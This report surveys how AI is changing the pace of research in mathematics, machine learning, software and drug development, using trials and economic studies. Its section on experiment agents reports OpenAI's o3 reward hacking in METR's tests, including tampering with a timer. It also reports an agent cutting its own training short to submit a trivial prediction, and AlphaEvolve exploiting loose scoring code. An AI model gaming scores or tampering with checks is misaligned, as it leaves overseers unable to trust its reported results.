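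To measure the overall pace, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been settled in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times that of the record year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect a higher share for AI, since a single counterexample settles the question.

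Mathematics is the clearest case of AI shortening the time from an idea to evidence on whether it works. This fits Amdahl's law, because a mathematician's project is almost entirely thinking and checking, and AI now does much of both.

### Agents that run machine-learning experiments

In machine learning, a model's score on data it hasn't seen shows how well it works. AI agents can now propose a change, write the code, train the model, read the score and then choose what to try next.

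Early agents often failed to complete their experiments. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system that wrote complete papers for $6 to $15 each. Coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, and others gave flawed or misleading results. Newer models write code more reliably. In the forecasting study by Bansal and colleagues, failed runs and unusable forecasts together removed only 7% of the ideas the agents tried. When two models wrote code for the same 66 ideas, their results nearly matched for 58 of them.

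Some of the remaining failures are hard to spot. In Bansal and colleagues' study, one model set its own time limit, stopped before training finished and submitted a trivial prediction. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the idea was bad, even though the run hadn't properly tested it.

An agent can also get a good score by cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer. Cheating was more than 40 times as common on these tasks as on METR's general software tasks, possibly because the model could read the scoring code. o3 is now an old model, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

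The speed of this work depends on computing time. At 15 minutes a run, the 288 experiments in that study would take three days on one machine. At a month a run, they would take 24 years. More machines can test several ideas at once, but each follow-up idea has to wait for the result it builds on, so two rounds of month-long runs take two months on any number of machines. Most agents try every candidate and keep what works, which suits 15-minute runs. With month-long runs, they would have to predict which ideas to skip.

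Easy checking also helps only if the agent uses it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when human graders applied that standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of when to try again.

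### Trials with software developers

Software has had automatic tests for decades, so it is a good place to measure how much time AI saves in ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers who knew their projects well worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

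The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and correcting the code took time. Automatic tests show whether a program runs, but a maintainer also cares whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project.

METR updated the result in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are also consistent with a slight slowdown. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

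New trials are hard to run because fewer and fewer developers will agree to work without the tools. The results also predate the agents of late 2026, which often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. But they do show that developers are poor judges of their own speed. If a laboratory asks its scientists how much time AI saves them, they could report a saving when AI is actually slowing them down.

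### Loopholes in the check

A search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find any gap between the score and what somebody wants. Suppose a program has to fit as many points as possible into a square with no two closer than one unit, and the scorer accepts distances of 0.999 to allow for rounding. The search will use that allowance to fit in an extra point. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited scoring code that allowed too much error in approximate answers. The remedies are exact arithmetic and a second check that the search never sees, but somebody has to notice the problem, rewrite the scorer and run the search again.

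Lean checks proofs exactly, but only against the statement it is given. Aletheia gave a sound proof for Erdős problem 75, which was not trivial as written, but outside experts then told the team that the question was not the intended one. Bloom's site had accurately copied a flawed question from Erdős's own paper. Lean would also have accepted a formal version of the proof, because the proof was correct for the question as written.

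### Reading the proofs and choosing the questions

A computer can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Erdős problem 728, the first whose solution mathematicians credited to an AI system working alone, had a Lean proof by 4 January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a second run of the same system simplified the proof two days later, and translates the Lean code into an argument that people can read.

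OpenAI's October release raises the same problem on a much larger scale. It contains 722 papers, one of them 199 pages long. If an expert needed a week for each paper, reading them all would take about 14 working years. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, calls this prospect "proof indigestion".

Whether this delay matters depends on what the result is for. A programmer who needs a faster algorithm can use one without understanding the proof that it works. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to come once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, unless people leave that to AI as well.

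Choosing and preparing the problems also still takes human work. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a Lean-based agent, solved eight problems from a well-known list in algebra. Mathematicians first picked problems that looked tractable. Aristotle tended to stop working on problems it identified as open, so they reworded some problems and split others into parts. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out what Erdős meant in many ambiguous problems.

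In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should decide the future of their subject rather than try to predict it, including which mathematics is interesting enough to pursue. An AI system can help with that choice, but a proof checker can't, because it accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important.

Software security shows that when discoveries become easier to make, their total number can grow faster than the number of important ones. Reports of vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit, have risen quickly in 2026, partly because of AI. But *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the severe categories have generally grown less, and that the number of flaws known to have been used in real attacks has grown much more slowly than the total.

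## Drug pipelines: speed, hit rates and clinical results

A proof checker can verify a theorem in seconds, but no computer can yet check whether a drug helps patients. Companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people since 2020, and every candidate has to go through much the same stages. The candidates' records show how much of the time AI saves early in development still remains when development ends.

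### From target to candidate

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, make and test variants, and nominate one molecule as the preclinical candidate, which goes on to the safety tests required before human trials.

Insilico Medicine (2026), a Hong Kong-listed company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to nominate a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for conventional programmes. It makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme. The company has nominated 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials. Its rival Recursion took 18 months to go from a biological finding to a candidate called REC-1245 and describes this as more than twice as fast as the industry average, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey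 by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

The companies choose their own baselines, which affects how large their speedups appear. When the British firm Exscientia announced DSP-1181, generally credited as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, it said that exploratory research had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual 4.5 years. A 12-month programme is 4.5 times as fast as that baseline, but only 2.5 times as fast as the lower end of Insilico's baseline, 2.5 years. Insilico's average also covers only the programmes that produced a candidate, so a project abandoned after two years would not lengthen it.

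Even if Insilico's figures are accurate, the time saved is a modest share of drug development. The midpoints of its ranges are 39 months for a conventional programme and 15 months for its own, a difference of two years. An average drug takes almost ten years to get from nonclinical testing to approval. If discovery ends before nonclinical testing begins, AI cuts the total from about 13 years to 11, or by 15%.

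A company also has to build its software and find a disease worth working on. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 conference abstract covering 63 companies with AI-enabled drugs in human trials. The median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first phase 1 trial. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to turn AlphaFold into drugs, expected to start trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but by July it had not named a drug candidate.

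### Antibodies designed by computer

Antibodies are proteins that stick to a specific target, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Researchers used to find them by immunising animals or screening huge collections of antibodies. When researchers first designed antibodies by computer, they still had to make thousands to millions of designs to find a few that stuck.

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies for a target without any known antibody to copy. Its developers used it to design 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. In laboratory tests, 16% of the designs bound to their targets, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. Going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks.

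Success varied widely between targets. Only half of them had a hit, whereas 20 designs per target would have produced at least one hit for 97% of targets if every design had the average 16% chance of binding. The hits must therefore have been clustered, with about six for each target where the model succeeded. A laboratory can skip months of screening if its target is easy, and finds out in two weeks if it is hard. More recent systems let an AI agent run the design work from a written description of the goal.

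To become a drug, an antibody that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid affecting other proteins, and be safe. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. A hundredfold improvement in the hit rate for binding will increase the number of drugs only if binding was the step limiting that number.

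### Capable's 24-hour loop

Designing a drug takes many rounds, so shorter rounds save time. LabGenius, a London company that combines AI design with robotic tests, typically needs four six-week rounds to arrive at an antibody, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Capable, the San Francisco start-up that reorganised its laboratory for speed, completes a round in a day.

The company is recruiting engineers to connect robotic arms and liquid-handling machines, which supports Blekhman's view that the reorganisation, not the AI, made it fast. But the two changes help each other. Suppose that in a six-week round, chemists take one week to choose the next molecules, and making and testing them takes five.

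| | Choosing molecules | Making and testing | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 7 days | 35 days | 42 days |
| AI chooses | Under an hour | 35 days | 35 days |
| Reorganised laboratory | 7 days | 1 day | 8 days |
| Both | Under an hour | 1 day | 1 day |

In this example, AI alone saves a sixth of the time, while the reorganisation alone saves four-fifths. Once tests take a day, the week spent choosing is the bottleneck, and AI makes the round eight times faster. AI therefore speeds up a laboratory much more if its tests are already fast.

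Four one-day rounds would replace 24 weeks with four days, provided that the quick tests measure the same things as the slow ones. This would save a little over five months on a path of about ten years. The larger benefit is that a chemist could try more ideas, because 24 weeks would allow more than 100 one-day rounds instead of four slower ones.

### How often AI-derived drugs pass their trials

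*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first systematic count of how these drugs perform in trials. It found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the historical average, and about 40% passed phase 2, which is typical. According to ProMarket, the count came from the Boston Consulting Group and covered about two dozen molecules.

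The newest comparison is in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). IQVIA, which sells data and runs trials for drug makers, compared AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs at companies of the same kind and size. This baseline is fairer than a historical average because small companies may choose and drop drugs differently from large ones. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the other drugs. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which kept the AI-enabled group small.

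Roland argues that the ordinary phase 2 result is good news, because if AI had only pushed weak drugs through phase 1, more of them would then have failed in phase 2. This is fair, but the phase 1 gain is worth less than it may seem. The table shows how many drugs have to enter each phase for one to win approval, using the average pass rates for all drugs from the start of this report.

| Drugs entering each phase per approval | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
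|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rates | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises from 60% to 75% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises from 36% to 45% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Both improvements raise a pass rate by a quarter and save the same number of phase 1 trials. The improvement in phase 2 also saves one phase 2 trial for every approved drug, and those trials are larger and longer. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and their co-authors compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development and found that better success around phase 2 has the largest effect. Most AI work, however, goes into finding molecules, where data are plentiful.

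Passing phase 1 is also little evidence that a drug works, because the trial usually involves 20 to 100 people and tests whether the drug is safe and at what dose. Jayatunga and colleagues conclude from their phase 1 figures that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, meaning that the body absorbs and tolerates them. A molecule can have these properties but act on a protein that has nothing to do with the disease. According to Shaywitz, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, says the industry has become good at making drugs for a chosen target but often chooses the wrong target.

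The choice of targets may also make AI's record look better than it is. Roland found that most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. If earlier drugs have shown that blocking a protein is safe, a new drug that blocks it is more likely to succeed, whether or not AI designed it. Koller counted 37 targets that each had more than 50 drugs aimed at them in 2024. These targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in development.

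There are still very few clinical results. The conference abstract counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. If the true phase 2 pass rate were the ordinary 36%, five or more of eight drugs would still pass about 12% of the time. If AI had raised the rate to 60%, three or fewer would pass about 17% of the time. Researchers would need about 95 completed phase 2 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 50%.

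Trackers also count different drugs. Trial registries don't record whether a company used AI, and another tracker cited by IntuitionLabs listed more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026. The label "AI-designed" can cover a drug whose target and structure both came from software, or one for which software only narrowed a list of candidates. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a borderline case, a phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck in which AI picks the features of each patient's tumour that the treatment should attack. The case is borderline because AI is part of the treatment but did not discover a drug.

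### Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib has one of the strongest claims to being called an AI-discovered drug. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and other software then designed rentosertib to block it. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

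The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

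| Group | Total per day | Change in lung capacity after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | Fell by 20.3 ml |
| 30 mg once a day | 30 mg | No meaningful improvement |
| 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg | No meaningful improvement |
| 60 mg once a day | 60 mg | Rose by 98.4 ml |

The results for the two smaller doses come from GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. Insilico describes the overall pattern as a response that grows with the dose. That description doesn't fit the third row well, since those patients took the same daily amount as the group that improved. Perhaps the drug works only when its level in the blood peaks high enough, which a single large dose achieves better than two small ones. The pattern could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 18 patients and the trial tested three doses. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of looking good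 at each dose, it would look good at one or more of them up to 14% of the time.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip the larger phase 2b trial that often comes next and go directly to phase 3 in China. This may save years, but any time saved would come from accepting more risk, not from using AI. Exenatide, for example, entered its last trial based on a 62-patient result and failed.

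The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients. The first patient joined in September 2026, and the trial's registry entry lists October 2029 for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. That is 37 months from first patient to main results, even though each patient is treated for only a year and 47 hospitals are taking part. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. The trial, which comes after AI's contribution, will therefore last at least twice as long as the 12 to 18 months Insilico needs to produce a candidate.

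### Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill near approval

The drug closest to approval, zasocitinib, has a weaker claim to the label. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulation and machine learning. The drug's target, an immune-system protein called TYK2, was already known. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, has declined to call it the first AI-approved drug because the discovery dates from 2020.

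Takeda tested the pill, zasocitinib, in two randomised, double-blind phase 3 trials of adults with moderate to severe plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. The trials included a placebo group and a group on an existing drug (Beaney, 2025, *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill*). After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. More than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60 (AJMC, 2026).

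A separate trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same protein. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that at week 16, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA has given the application a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027.

This is the first strong evidence that computer-aided design can improve on an existing drug. The evidence that it speeds up development is weaker. The FDA's decision will come six to seven years after the compound was identified, compared with an average of almost ten years from the start of nonclinical testing. But Sotyktu's success had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps psoriasis, and a drug's effect on skin is visible within weeks. The team testing exenatide in Parkinson's disease had neither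 advantage.

### Candidates that failed

Several of the best-known early candidates have failed. BenevolentAI, a British company, tested a cream called BEN-2293 on 91 adults with eczema for 28 days. The cream was safe, but it did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's targets. After the result came out in April 2023, the company cut 180 jobs. Exscientia's partner abandoned DSP-1181 in 2022, two years after the drug entered human trials.

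Recursion's drug REC-994, for clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain, is a less clear-cut case. In phase 2, lesions shrank in half of the patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the drug as safe, with little evidence of how well it worked. Recursion dropped it in May 2025 along with two other clinical programmes. A company with more money might have run another trial, so the decision partly reflected whether the drug was worth further investment.

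Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a candidate for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In a small early trial, the company measured neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. The level should have fallen if the drug was protecting the cells, but it rose. The drug never reached phase 2. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) counts this among the field's high-profile setbacks.

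The failure was a setback for Verge, but a drug that doesn't work wastes the least time and money when it fails early. Suppose one drug in ten works and a full test in patients takes a team three years. Suppose the team can also add a six-month early check that stops 70% of the drugs that don't work.

| Early check | Average time per drug | Share of drugs that succeed | Team-years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
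| None | 3.0 years | 10% | 30 |
| Stops no good drugs | 1.6 years | 10% | 16 |
| Also stops 30% of the good drugs | 1.5 years | 7% | 22 |
| Also stops half of the good drugs | 1.5 years | 5% | 29 |

An accurate check almost halves the work needed for each success, even though it lowers the share of drugs that reach the full test. The gain disappears if the check rejects too many good drugs. The value of Verge's early failure therefore depends on how well the blood protein predicts patients' outcomes.

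Companies sometimes halt development of drug candidates for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Generate:Biomedicines took an AI-designed antibody against the Covid-19 virus "from computer to clinic in just 17 months", then paused its development as a preventive treatment because the market had changed.

### Has AI shortened the trials themselves?

Clinical development has not sped up so far across the industry as a whole. Roland reports that the time from first trial to the end of development grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because recruitment was slow, and the gaps between trials also grew. The figures contain no evidence that the slowdown would have been worse without AI, though that is possible.

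Recruitment also takes much of the time in the newest trials. Generate:Biomedicines began phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it improved with AI, around the turn of 2026. The two trials need 786 people each, and the company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028, so the last patient would start treatment more than two years after the trials began.

Investors and researchers disagree about how much AI can help here. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital told Axios that he expects it to handle statistics, final data cleaning and writing documents for regulators. He doubts it will do the hard part, negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients at each. Shaywitz is more hopeful and expects AI to improve how trials find suitable patients and choose hospitals. He adds that patients still have to take the drug for long enough to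 show how the disease progresses. In the rentosertib trial, perfect recruitment could have removed much of the 25 months around the 12-month treatment, but not the treatment time itself.

A company can also save time by skipping trials that are likely to fail. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, a Reuters report (Beasley, 2026), describes start-ups that simulate a trial on virtual patients in a month or less. In July 2026 one of them, BioinvestGPT, forecast that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease, would bring no significant benefit. The drug's late-stage trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value because investors had expected the trial to succeed.

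BioinvestGPT gave Reuters six forecasts before the results were known, and five were right. That record is limited evidence of skill. If all six had been phase 3 trials with the usual pass rate of about 65%, someone who predicted success every time would have got at least five right about one time in three. The del-desiran forecast is stronger evidence because it went against what most people expected. A few dozen forecasts published in advance, failures included, would show whether drug companies should rely on them. The industry spends roughly $140 billion on human trials each year, and a large share of that is at stake because most of the drugs it tests fail.

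Trials would also end sooner if doctors had an early measure of effect, such as a blood test that shows within weeks whether a drug is working. Koller hopes that AI and better measurements of human biology will provide some of these markers. Shaywitz worked on such markers at Merck almost two decades ago and found that colleagues wanted a great deal of proof before they would stop developing a drug because of one. Regulators require far more proof before they accept a marker as the main result of a trial. Researchers have to get that proof by recording both the early marker and the eventual outcome in many patients, which means running the long trials first.

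No single company has much reason to pay for this. A firm that invents a molecule can patent it and keep most of the profit, but a proven marker also helps its competitors. Shaywitz therefore looks to disease charities, public funders and groups of companies that share the cost to fund it. Meanwhile, US health regulators announced measures in early October 2026 to speed up trials. An official said these could open a path for predictive AI in clinical development.

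## Studies of research output, including one that was disowned

Drug trials take so long that few AI-designed drugs have finished them. Papers, patents and laboratory data appear sooner, so some researchers look for AI's effect there. They compare fields, firms or scientists before and after a prediction tool becomes available, and try to rule out other causes of any change.

Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on well-studied proteins and 20 on obscure ones, and a new tool helps only with the obscure ones. A few years later, they publish 110 and 25 a year. Output has grown by 10% on well-studied proteins and 25% on obscure ones, so the tool's estimated effect is a gain of about 14% (1.25/1.10). Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that output on both kinds of protein would have grown at the same rate without the tool. Researchers can't observe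 that, but they can check whether the two grew at the same rate before the tool arrived.

### AlphaFold in the laboratory

AlphaFold is a good test case because it arrived suddenly and does one clear job. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape governs what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later it had published predictions for nearly every known protein, more than 200 million.

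*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found almost no change in the rate at which laboratories solved protein structures after AlphaFold's release, though the rate should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. The study examined 61,638 structures deposited in the public Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period came from data collected after the release.

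Biologists have good reasons to keep running experiments. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a drug attached. In one comparison with about 100 experimental structures, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

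Laboratories did use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists grow crystals of a protein, scatter X-rays off them and work out the protein's shape from the pattern. The last step is easier with a similar protein as a template, and before 2021 someone had to have found the template's shape by experiment. Among proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, the share solved with a template was just under 50% before AlphaFold and rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. This probably saves time on the analysis, but scientists still have to grow the crystals.

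The effect was clearer among scientists who use structures in other research. Hill and Stein tracked papers on 546,646 proteins, of which only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Papers on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, with the increase reaching 35% to 40% by 2024. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, was studying how zebrafish sperm recognise an egg when AlphaFold's structure for an obscure protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that the protein works with two other sperm proteins. The team then had to run experiments to confirm the idea.

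This estimate can't show whether scientists did more research in total. If papers on solved proteins fell from 100 to 90 and papers on unsolved ones rose from 100 to 110, the comparison would show a 22% gain even though the total stayed the same. But it is good evidence that research shifted toward unsolved proteins, and AlphaFold is the likely cause. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones.

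As a measure of early drug research, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules act on a given protein. They found no increase for the unsolved proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Another possible explanation is that drug research has to wait for slow work in cells and animals to show that a protein matters in a disease. The protein's shape alone can't establish that.

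### Do laboratories now solve more unfamiliar proteins?

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn laboratories towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence. After 2021, deposits rose 41% more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage, and deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose 64% more. Few proteins have no coverage, so it is more realistic to compare the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter, which gives gains of 14% and 21% respectively.

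The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not rise, and these proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Laboratories more often studied known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which is useful for drug design. They deposited fewer structures from unfamiliar families. Mohnen and Gans worry about the next generation of tools, which will learn from these deposits.

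*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. Before AlphaFold, the share of novel proteins among those solved by laboratories was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins that it predicts confidently.

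Neither method is decisive. Sun and colleagues extended a straight line from past years, but a long decline can level off for reasons other than AlphaFold. Scientists who work on unsolved proteins have the most reason to use AlphaFold, so a link between citing it and studying novel proteins doesn't show which caused which. Mohnen and Gans compared different proteins in the same years, so their method would miss any benefit that reached all proteins equally. They also found that part of the decline in first structures had started before AlphaFold.

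The evidence is more consistent for scientists who only use structures. Sun and colleagues found that research on neglected human genes had been declining until 2021, but by the end of their study was 29% above its 2020 level. This fits Hill and Stein's result.

Google DeepMind paid for a broader assessment by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, covering some 5 million publications, patents and other documents. It found that researchers linked to AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers and laboratories linked to it published 5.1% more, much like those linked to other recent advances in the field. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the assessment's finding that AlphaFold users submitted over 40% more novel structures, but users may differ from non-users in many ways. The Innovation Growth Lab describes the effect on applied innovation as moderate and mixed.

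### Genetic maps and drug companies

Drug companies have a longer record with gene maps. Like a ranking, these maps narrow thousands of candidates to a few promising ones, though they aren't AI tools.

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease to find genetic differences associated with it. Tranchero (2023) found in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* that these studies led companies to invest more in the genes the studies flagged, but that about a third of this investment went to false positives. Companies that already knew the biology chose better, so an easily produced list of leads is most useful to people who can tell which ones to ignore.

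Kao (2023), in *Charted Territory*, estimated that public maps of the mutations found in cancers raised private investment in clinical trials by 66%. The increase was larger among companies that had already tested drugs for related diseases. An earlier version put the increase at 50% and also found that the maps improved companies' decisions, including decisions to stop developing a drug. Few results in this literature cover dropping ideas as well as starting them.

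### The streetlight effect

Information about past results can also slow discovery. In an old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this with 180 people in an online game.

Five players face five mountains, each hiding one kind of gem. A mountain has a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The players take turns choosing a mountain and may choose the same one. Everyone then sees what the chosen mountains held, and the players choose again. For each choice, a player earns the gem's full value, even if others chose the same mountain. In some rounds, the players learn what one mountain holds before they start.

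In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The table shows what each player should earn on average if everyone plays sensibly.

| What players know at the start | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Where a topaz is | 4.0 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Where a ruby is | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Where a diamond is | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |

Players do worse when they know where a ruby is than when they know nothing. A player who ignores the ruby and explores gives up 2 on average for a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which would add 5 at the next choice. The expected gain of 1 is less than the 2 given up, so each player would like somebody else to explore, and nobody does. But a diamond would add 5 for each of the five players, so the group's expected gain is 5.

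Real players behaved partly as the theory predicts. Over 720 rounds, knowing the location of a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 39 percentage points, compared with knowing nothing. It also made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and lowered their earnings by about 5%. Knowing the location of a topaz made no significant difference. The ruby's effect weakened when only three players could earn from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

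Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead. In 1999, scientists found that the real cause was ABCA1, a gene that Robin's analysis also pointed to in its work on blindness. Early searches for the cause of Gardner syndrome, which produces growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists kept searching widely and found the gene in 1991, eight years before the Tangier discovery.

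The wider data cover 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. The team scored each gene by the strength of the evidence linking it to a disease, and compared diseases by the best lead that scientists had found by 2000. In the main analysis, diseases with a middling lead were 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came 1.7 years later on average. The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years. The effect was strongest for diseases that few scientists worked on, and the team found no significant effect for diseases that many worked on.

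To check whether diseases with middling leads are simply harder, the team used the fact that scientists tend to start with human genes that also exist in mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads. Breakthroughs came later for those diseases, which suggests that the leads themselves caused some of the delay.

### More papers on fewer topics

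An AI tool that learns from published results could draw a whole field toward topics that are already well studied. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI.

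Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Those gaps are far larger than the 2.5% that the Innovation Growth Lab found for AlphaFold, and much of the difference probably reflects who adopts AI, because ambitious scientists in well-equipped laboratories would publish more anyway. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

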